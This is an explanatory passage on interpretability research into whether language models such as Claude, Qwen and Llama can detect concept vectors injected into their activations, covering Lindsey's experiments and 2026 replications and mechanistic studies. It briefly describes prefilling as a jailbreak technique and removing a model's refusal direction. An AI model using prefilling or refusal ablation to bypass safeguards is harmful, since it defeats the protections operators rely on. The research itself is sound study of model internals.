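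For the main experiments Lindsey used a simpler recipe that works for any word. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", for example, and recorded its activations at the last token before its reply. He did the same for 100 other words, such as gondolas, laughter and bacon, and subtracted their average:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a_w$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations at one layer. The subtraction removes what is common to being asked about anything at all. The researcher then adds the vector to the model's activations at the same layer while the model works on a different text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* writes this step as

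$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is what the model has computed at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three. If the activations for bread are (4, 1, 2) and the average for the other words is (1, 1, 3), the bread vector is (3, 0, −1). At strength 2, the software adds (6, 0, −2) to the activations, and the later layers carry on from the altered numbers. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect ends when the software stops adding the vector.

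The user first tells the model that they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials, with the other half as controls. After the model replies "Ok", the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Because the injection continues during the reply, a strong enough bread vector makes the model write about bread, and after a sentence or two anyone could tell from the text what the researcher had planted. But when the model starts its reply, the text in front of it is the same on every trial, so a reader couldn't tell an injection from a control. If the model starts differently on the two kinds of trial, the difference must come from its activations. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed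 to detect a thought before or while naming the concept.

### About one trial in five

Lindsey tested 50 words, including dust, origami, secrecy and milk, at many layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply was coherent, claimed a detection, and then correctly named the concept.

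| What Claude Opus 4.1 received | Result |
|---|---|
| No injection | Claimed a thought in 0 of 100 trials |
| A word's vector, at the best layer and strength | Detected and named it in about 20% of trials |
| The same, with an invitation to discuss any concept if it detected nothing | Detected it in 18% of 50 trials |
| A random vector, as large as a concept vector at strength 8 | Claimed a thought in 9 of 100 trials |
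| A word's vector, with no explanation of the experiment | Possible detection in 2 of 50 trials |

Claude Opus 4 also succeeded about 20% of the time. With 50 trials, that is only about ten successes, which would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many settings also tends to inflate the success rate, although the similar rate in the third row suggests that luck didn't contribute much. The lack of false claims in 100 control trials is stronger evidence, because a model that wrongly claimed a thought 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of making none.

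In one successful trial, Lindsey injected the vector for "dust" at strength 2, about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. The model reported noticing something unusual, then described a sense of dust that felt "artificially prominent in my processing", and concluded that it had probably detected an injected thought about dust. The experiment can confirm only that there was an injection and that it was about dust. Lindsey warns that the other details, such as how the thought felt, may be confabulated. When he injected "constellations", the reply named Orion and the Big Dipper, though he had injected neither.

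The model failed on most trials. When the injected concept was "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the output, since nothing else would have brought up an ocean, but the model wrongly denied detecting it. The model came closer when "amphitheaters" was injected in a later layer. It denied detecting anything, described its state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then correctly reported the injection. That trial still counted as a failure because the model had already written the word before it reported the injection.

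Detection depended on both the layer and the strength at which the concept was planted. At low strengths the model usually reported nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated the model's response, a condition Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "dust" planted too strongly, the model reported an actual speck of dust, and with "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. In Opus 4.1 the success rate peaked at one layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and in later layers the model sometimes mentioned the concept without claiming to have detected anything.

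#### Could the vector just make the model say yes?

If adding a vector makes a model more agreeable or less sure of itself, it might answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose right answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether the model has a special interest in fruits. The model didn't say yes any more often. This is a useful check but not a strict one, because the answers to most of these questions are much more obvious than whether one has an injected thought, and a mild push might change only the less certain answer. (Replications in 2026 used closer controls.)

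The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the quickest way to do so. When the model was invited to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it could bring up bread without claiming a detection. It still claimed detections about as often, which counts against this explanation.

Another doubt is that Sonnet 4, which judged the replies, was told to count "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as a success, even though this is close to the sentence about love that Lindsey's last criterion was meant to exclude. The dust reply is better evidence because the claim that something was unusual came first.

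#### Noticing and naming

Lindsey thought it was less interesting that the model could name the concept than that it could answer "yes" when asked whether it noticed one. A model with a bread vector in it tends to talk about bread anyway, so once it has answered "yes", it will probably get the word right. But to answer "yes", it has to compare its activations in some way with what would be expected from the context.

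Results from vectors without a clear meaning support treating detection and identification separately. When Lindsey subtracted a concept vector instead of adding it, Opus 4.1 claimed to notice a thought about as often as with ordinary concepts, at strength 4. But the words it named for these vectors, and for random ones, had no discernible pattern and included "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspected that the model was right that something had been added but was confabulating what it was. Among ordinary concepts, Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", though it also had some success with famous people, countries, objects and verbs.

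The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without that explanation, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had detected the specific concept. One described "grand concert halls or amphitheaters" made of cognitive structure when the injected word was "amphitheaters". The ability may exist without the explanation, but on this evidence it would rarely show up in an ordinary conversation.

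### Telling a thought from a text

Lindsey had computed his vectors from the model's activations while it read words. An injected "bread" might therefore affect the model much as the word "bread" in its prompt would, in which case the model would be misreading its input and not reporting a thought. To test this, he gave the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept only while the model processed that sentence. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which uses the same technique, writes it for the token at position $i$ as

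$$h_i' = \begin{cases} h_i + \alpha v & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the sentence} \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On some trials the model had to say what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and on others it had to repeat the sentence. It passed if it gave a word related to the injected concept in the first case and copied the sentence exactly in the second. Sonnet 4 scored the word replies by matching each to one of ten words, only one of which was the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

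All the models passed both tests for the same sentence and concept at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The same layer as before worked best in Opus 4.1. The injection had evidently not overwritten the sentence, because the model could still copy it. The prompt determined whether the model reported the sentence or the concept.

This is weaker evidence of introspection than the dust trials. When a model has to name a word at once, a bread vector in its activations can lead it to say "bread" without any introspection. Lindsey found the result unsurprising because earlier research had shown that middle and late layers contain more abstract information than the text itself. The result was also fragile, since the Opus models did substantially worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

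### Words put in the model's mouth

Anyone who can edit a conversation can write part of the assistant's side of it, which is called prefilling. People use it to get models to break their rules, by making it look as if the model has already agreed. Lindsey again asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but this time he prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

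The models could have worked this out in two ways. A model could reread the sentence about the clock and judge that "bread" is an unlikely response to it, which an outsider could do just as well. Or it could consult what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of what it was about to say, which Lindsey calls its prior intention.

To find out which, Lindsey left the text unchanged and injected the bread vector while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled "bread". He calls this a retroactive injection, which confused some readers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explained that this doesn't require going back in time, because the model processes the whole conversation to write its next reply. A researcher can alter the activations at any earlier position, which affects later positions.

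With the matching concept in place, Opus 4.1 became significantly less likely to disown the word, within a certain range of layers. It also invented reasons for having said it. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retreated from it partway through. (Lindsey still counted such a reply as accepting the word.)

Lindsey injected a vector for a different word in the same place to test whether any disturbance would reduce the denials. Injecting the bread vector after the prefilled word, while the model processed the question about it, didn't have a similar effect to injecting it earlier. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, in case the injection had changed what it read.

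The result suggests that the model draws on its earlier activations when it judges whether a word was its own. Nobody had asked it to look for planted thoughts, so this is the closest the study comes to introspection in ordinary use. The experiment shows that a planted internal state can change what the model reports, which is good evidence that the report is grounded in that state. But the report was false, because the model never chose "bread", and its explanations of why it said the word were confabulated.

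The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, and the layer that had worked best for detecting planted thoughts had no effect here. Lindsey concluded that the model has several separate mechanisms rather than one general faculty of introspection.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

The last experiment asked whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as aquariums, while writing it. A second version told it *not* to think about aquariums. In both, the model had to write nothing but the sentence. He then compared its activations $h$ on the sentence with the concept vector $v$, using cosine similarity:

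$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. As a baseline, he also compared the activations with vectors for other words that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

The aquarium pattern was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, though it was often above the baseline even then. Offering a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, had much the same effect as the direct instructions. Statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" led to little or no difference, so the model was responding to the instruction and not just to the word "don't".

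Every model Lindsey tested showed the effect, and older ones often showed a larger gap between the two instructions. In the newer Opus 4.1, the pattern had faded to the baseline by the final layer, where the model settles on its next word, but in all the Claude 3 models it was still present there. Lindsey suggests that the newer models can hold a concept "silently", though he also offers a plainer explanation, that a more capable model is so sure of its next word that this drowns out everything else. Later research at Anthropic describes a small set of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that can be active without Claude saying that word.

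A model can follow an instruction to think about something without observing that it is doing so. Lindsey accepts that this experiment may not involve introspective awareness as he defined it, but includes it to give a fuller picture of what models can do with their internal states.

### Which models could do it

Lindsey compared how well nine released Claude models, from the Claude 3 family of 2024 to Opus 4.1, detected planted thoughts. He scored each model by subtracting its rate of false claims from its rate of successes. A model that claims to detect a thought on 40% of trials, whether or not one was planted, therefore gets no credit for its correct claims.

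Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, came first on this measure. They also did best at separating thoughts from text and showed the largest effect in the prefilling experiment. This could mean introspection improves as models become more capable, but among the other seven models, capability wasn't strongly related to success at detecting planted thoughts. Lindsey told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

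Post-training improved the results considerably. The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and no base model scored above zero once these false claims were subtracted from its correct detections. A base model given Lindsey's prompt continues a story about an AI with injected thoughts, and "yes" is a natural next line. In GPT-4, by contrast, post-training had made calibration worse.

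Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions of the same models, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusing requests. Some of these often falsely claimed to detect injections. But the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected real injections significantly more often than they claimed false ones, and the helpful-only versions of some older models did better than the released versions. Lindsey thinks the released versions are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, so their post-training partly hides an ability they have. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of open models, also traced the ability to post-training.

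Lindsey told Transformer that the ability had "emerged without training", by which he meant that nobody had trained the models to detect injected concepts. Still, the base models' results make it unlikely that the ability came from pretraining alone.

### The limits Lindsey set

The study concludes that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", but that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. The word "functional" leaves open whether any experience underlies the reports. Lindsey advises against strong inferences about consciousness, and Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that he avoids the term "self-awareness" because of its science-fiction overtones.

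He listed several weaknesses in the evidence. Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and different wording might change the results considerably. The vectors may carry meanings besides the intended one. The Claude models differ from each other in many ways, so comparing them can't establish why some did better. And models don't encounter injected concepts in training or normal use, so success here may be weak evidence that a model can report states that arise without injection.

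This last limit seems the most serious. Another LessWrong commenter compared detecting a foreign pattern to feeling a tap on the shoulder, and a person who feels the tap may still be unaware of her heartbeat. None of the four experiments tested whether Claude could report, for example, the two paths it uses to add 36 and 59.

Lindsey did not identify the mechanism either. He suggested that the models might have a detector for activations that are unusual for the context. Such a detector would have to be fairly sophisticated, since normal activations differ from one prompt to the next, and it might work only for certain kinds of concept. The ability to recognise prefilled words has an obvious practical use, because a model that can recognise words it didn't choose is harder to trick. He offered no such explanation for the detection of planted thoughts, except to infer that the mechanism must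 have developed for some other purpose.

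## Whether noticing a planted concept is introspection, 2026

Lindsey's experiment requires access to a model's activations, which only Anthropic has for Claude. Outside researchers therefore repeated it on open models, which anyone can download and alter. During 2026 they showed that the effect also occurs in models other than Claude and traced part of its cause. They also proposed several explanations that involve less self-knowledge than the word "introspection" suggests.

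### The effect in open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran a replication that injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at many layers and strengths, in almost 88,000 trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Both named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time. Neither made a false claim in its control trials, but Qwen had only 30 and Llama 50. If Qwen's true rate of false claims were 5%, it would still have about a one in five chance of making none in 30 trials.

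*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports the opposite result for the same model. Its author varied the layer and strength and found no case that met Lindsey's strict definition. Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict. Lindsey's definition requires the model to both detect and name the concept, and Llama seldom did both in Lederman and Mahowald's tests either. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent replies from their percentages and accepted any strength at which at least 5% of replies were coherent at every layer.

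Whether a model seems to have the ability can depend on the wording of the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that Qwen2.5-72B never reported an injection when the choice was between an injected thought and nothing. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a different procedure on the same model. Its accuracy was 55% with a plain prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt also included a document, accuracy was 79% to 94%, whatever the document's topic.

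Other models are less sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tried seven prompts on Qwen3-235B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Three of the prompts produced moderate detection and no false claims in either model. One of the three told the model to be conservative because only a fifth of the trials had an injection, though half did. But a prompt that asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, without mentioning injections, led to more false claims and fewer correct ones.

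### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey's control questions had such obvious answers that they couldn't rule out a mild push towards "yes" on every question. Suppose the score (logit) for "yes" starts 10 below the score for "no" on a control question and 1 below it on the question about injected thoughts. If an injection adds 2 to "yes" on both, the probability of "yes" stays below 0.1% on the control question but rises from 27% to 73% on the question about injected thoughts.

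According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found in 2025 that injecting a concept into Mistral-22B shifted the scores by similar amounts for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" But Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task that didn't require a "yes" or "no" answer.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's check with 15,000 trials on each model and got much the same result. Among the questions that each model normally answered correctly with "no", injection noticeably raised the rate of "yes" on only one question for Qwen, whether it has a special interest in fruits (23%), and one for Llama, whether snakes have eyelids (11%). They then wrote controls that resembled the injection prompt more closely. In one, the researcher claimed to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands,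 and to do so on half the trials. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered "no" to the cow question.

So a readiness to say "yes" to strange claims in this kind of prompt explains part of the effect, but not all of it, because at comparable settings Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought 30% to 60% of the time.

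Another of their controls was harder to interpret. While injecting a concept into the model, Lederman and Mahowald showed it a transcript and asked whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. The model being tested had no information about this, yet at many layers it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. They gave little weight to those layers and concentrated on the ones where the two rates differed. In an earlier version of the paper, they took the difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state.

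They have since lost confidence in that reading. The transcript had made the prompt about the other model longer, and when they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, it said "yes" less often too. With a short prompt about another model, the rate of "yes" was much higher, though often still below the rate when the model was asked about itself. This weakens the case all the more because they had used the same comparison to choose their best layers. The questions about hands and the cow are about as short as the original question and don't have this problem.

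Macar and colleagues tested the idea of a push towards "yes" more directly. If there is a single direction $u$ in the activations that promotes "yes", then injecting a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ pushes the answer by

$$\alpha\, v \cdot u$$

and injecting $-v$ pushes it by the same amount the other way. At most one of the two should make the model report a thought. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions led to detection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually missed, the figure was 3%. That rules out a single direction as the full explanation, though they also found one direction that accounts for a substantial part of the differences between concepts.

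### Asking where instead of whether

Researchers can deal with the problem more cleanly by asking a question that can't be answered with "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance*, from 2025, asked models which of several sentences an injection had altered. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, from September 2026, uses ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words, or nowhere, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use its own text as a clue.

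| Model | Right word, after an injection | "None", without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. These averages are slightly inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. They also obscure some poor results, such as Llama correctly answering "none" only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in random order. Injecting random vectors of the same size brought accuracy below chance, so the models weren't simply finding the largest disturbance.

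In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked how hard this task is. They altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers also publish versions saved during training. Then they trained a simple probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11% of the time, which is chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. Before any training, when the network's parameters were random, the probe was right 37% of the time. In a separate experiment on random networks, with no question in the prompt, a probe did better than chance when it read the activations 256 tokens after the sentences.

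An injection therefore leaves a trace that travels through the network even if the network has learned nothing. A trained model still has to learn to turn that trace into an answer, which is some achievement. But Rubin and colleagues are right that success here is little evidence that a model could report something less conspicuous, such as how it arrived at an answer. The result also depended heavily on the set-up. When the injection was made at a slightly later layer, the fully pretrained model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%.

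### "Apple"

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses in general were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts they had injected, even with the apples left out. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect them to say "river" for "ocean" or "milk" for "butter". (The scoring counted close associates as correct, so near misses of this kind wouldn't appear among the wrong guesses, but they would have raised the rate of correct naming, which was low.)

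"Apple" is apparently a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word with no concept injected. The same explanation doesn't work for Llama, which gives "apple" a probability of 0.01% and is more likely to name "cloud".

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect only *that* something is odd. On this view, a correct name comes later, from the drift towards the injected concept that Lindsey had also noted. They tested the idea by trying to change naming without changing detection:

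- When they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread", correct naming by Qwen rose by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. Without an injection, the odd reply never led to a false claim.
- When they stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but at the later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

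This fits the view that naming the concept is a by-product. It also bears on a worry that Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported. Injecting a bread vector can lead a model to write "bread" in this way. The vector has no such direct link to the idea of having received an injection. Macar and colleagues note that Morris and Plunkett therefore considered detecting an injection the strongest existing test against bypassing.

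Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that some content does get through. They injected one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked it to pick the concept from a numbered list in shuffled order. A leftover tendency to say "death" doesn't by itself produce the right digit. They measured success with mutual information, which is how much one learns about the injected concept $x$ from the model's answer $y$:

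$$I = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect answer gives 3.17 bits of information about which one was planted, and a random answer gives none. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, activations near the end of the network pointed to "programming" almost every time it was planted and to "death" 89% of the time it was planted, but never to "cats" or "bread".

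Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. A word on the list might stand out only because its concept is still active. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and add that the answers carried the most information with a prompt where detection was no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve naming, but two larger models showed no significant link.

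This supports Lindsey's warning that models may confabulate the details of a planted thought, but it doesn't count against detection itself. Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people get a real signal that something has happened and then invent a story about what it was.

### An odd state or an altered one

Singh and colleagues accept that models detect injections and ask what the models are detecting. In their view, a test of introspection has to meet two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. In second-order computation, the model has a representation *about* one of its own states, such as "my normal processing was disturbed".

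They explain the second condition with an analogy from programming. Every program uses the values in its memory, but some programs can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A language model's answers always depend on its activations. When it judges whether a film review is positive, it reads the answer from its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, a device that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers at some layer get too large could be very accurate without representing itself as having been altered.

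Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, since the text is the same with and without the vector. But in Lindsey's experiment, the model was in an unusual state on every trial with an injection, so a model that detects any sort of oddness would do just as well as one that detects interference with its activations.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with a strange prompt but no injection, which they call the "gaslight" condition. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi, that nothing else mattered, and that every response had to mention it, and then gave the usual description of the experiment. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary controls. Llama 3.1 8B said "injected" on 33% of prompt-only trials, 36%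 of trials with a real injection and 20% of controls.

When the prompt itself makes a model process a concept such as sushi, neither "injected thought" nor "nothing" is a good answer. The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. With their main wording, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and tended to answer "injected thought". With a more conversational wording, it answered as follows.

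| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed the prompt only | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, Llama was about as likely to attribute the interference to the prompt as to the injection. It clearly failed to identify the cause, but its answers were still slightly informative. Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after an injection as after a strange prompt. When it reported either kind of interference, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a strange prompt.

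The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. For each model, Singh and colleagues used the layer and strength that gave the most correct answers in their search, and for Llama 70B this was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early is close to a change in the input, so a model might well confuse the two. Lindsey's best results came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Gemma's low score may have a similar cause, since Macar and colleagues got about 39% detection from the same model with an injection at layer 37 of 62.

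Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. They point out that a real monitor could detect the content of a state without identifying its source, much as a person can have a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it or remembered it. A model could also pass the test with two simple detectors. The test shows that accuracy in Lindsey's original design doesn't distinguish a monitor of internal states from a general detector of oddness.

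*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the choice between the two. It argues that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report is accurate, depends on the change and doesn't merely translate the change into words. It also offers some evidence that the models don't simply confuse text with injection. When the researchers replaced one of the ten words in the list with the concept word and injected nothing, the models seldom picked its position, though a stray word is a much milder disturbance than a page about being obsessed with sushi.

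### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment that doesn't involve injection. Li Ji-An and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models could monitor their own activations. They gave a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", measured how strongly its activations pointed in a particular direction, and labelled each sentence high or low accordingly. The model then saw some sentences with their labels and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did well above chance without being told what the labels meant.

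In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to tell wrongful acts from innocent ones. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging whether the act was wrong, as any reader could. To remove that clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the "wrongful" and "innocent" labels before training the probe. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer had a meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always giving the more common label.

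In the other version, the direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Here the researchers trained a probe using only the model's input layer and none of its later processing. With 100 to 400 training sentences, the probe predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. For example, a model knows that the capital of France is Paris but reads that it is Rome. The labels described, on a three-level scale, how strongly each city showed up in the model's activations.

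| Accuracy on three-level labels | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe that saw only "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The probe learned from 450 examples and the model from 30, so comparing their performance isn't entirely fair. Still, if two names are enough to predict the labels this well, the model's success doesn't show that it used any other information.

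The shuffled labels are weaker evidence that models have *no* access to their activations. People can't report an arbitrary combination of the signals in their brains either, but nobody concludes from this that they can't introspect. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the published results and accept that a better version of the test might show privileged access.

### Evidence carriers and gates

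Macar and colleagues found a two-stage mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B, which one might not expect if detection were a crude side effect of disturbing the network. Just after the injected layer, a very large number of features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Each contributes only a little. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and changes of subject.

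Later layers contain "gate" features, which promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. The evidence carriers suppress them, and once their activity falls low enough, the model can answer "Yes". An injection in the opposite direction also suppresses the gates, which explains why the model can detect both of two opposite vectors.

To check this, the researchers reset the top gates to their activity in a run without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they began the model's answer for it, it could still name the concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into an ordinary one, the model reported a thought up to 25% of the time, though none had been injected. Removing the features that most promote "yes" made no real difference.

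The same study traced the ability to DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the base model and the version trained on example answers made so many false claims of detection that their correct ones meant nothing. The first version to avoid false claims had gone through DPO. The ability appeared regardless of the pairs' subject matter. When the researchers swapped the better and worse answers, the model claimed detection less often with an injection than without one.

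This can be reconciled with Rubin's finding that a base OLMo model can locate an altered sentence, since the tasks differ. Pretraining may be enough for an injection to influence the model's answer, while DPO adds a reliable default answer of "no" that this influence must overcome.

#### Suppressing refusals

Post-training also teaches models to refuse requests, and often to deny having thoughts. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected and named 24.1% of injections, up from 4.6%. The gap between correct and false claims widened from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points, so the model hadn't just become more likely to say "yes".

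They got an even larger improvement by training one extra vector, which they added to the model at all times. On concepts left out of the training, detection rose by 75 points with no false claims. They argue that the vector brings out an existing ability, because the best layers for injection stayed much the same. That's plausible, but they trained the vector on examples of correct reports. Removing refusals is better evidence of an existing ability, because it involved no such examples.

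#### A prompt that explains how it could work

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues brought out the ability with text alone. A model stores some of its intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The researchers injected a concept vector only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Any sign of the injection had to come from the stored results.

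By default, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Neither filler text of the same length nor an upbeat text about gardening had much effect with this question.

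Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in their two models on trials where the model denied detecting anything. Gates that enforce a default "no" could be the cause, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test this.

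Their other results make the rise to 39.9% harder to interpret. Answers to obvious questions barely changed after an injection, but answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as the one about snakes' eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points. The document worked even better when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as extra training instead of an injection, so the model evidently couldn't tell what had been done to it. The same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B. The most successful question was whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with no mention of injections, and the researchers concede that a model could answer this from the concept's direct effect.

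#### Heads that decide whether and where

The September study of ten labelled words found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. About 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of the total, affect whether the model names a position or answers "none". One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the models tended to name that word instead, though less consistently in Gemma. When they reset the gate heads, the models mostly stopped naming positions, even if the router heads still had the information.

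Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. The later study used a different task and searched for groups of heads that work together, so both findings may be right. The studies agree on the more important point, that a default "no" has to be overridden before the model reports a change.

#### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, takes a broader approach and asks which internal states a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at one token $t$ would change the final layer at that token or any later one $t'$, averaged over a thousand texts:

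$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

This method lists the words that the model's activations at a given moment make it more likely to say, either then or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after an instruction to "introspect deeply", the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

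Only a small part of the model's activity is in this form. When the researchers suppressed that part, Claude could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares it to the few things people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping, as opposed to what the brain does unnoticed, such as adjusting posture.

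If this is right, models can report some of the states they reason with, and there is a principled reason why they can't report most of the others. This doesn't yet answer Singh and colleagues, because being ready to say "bread" is different from representing that one is thinking about bread. The study comes closest to answering them with a case in which Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have. "Damn" appeared among the words it was ready to say, which looks like a reaction to its own state.

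### What each side accepts

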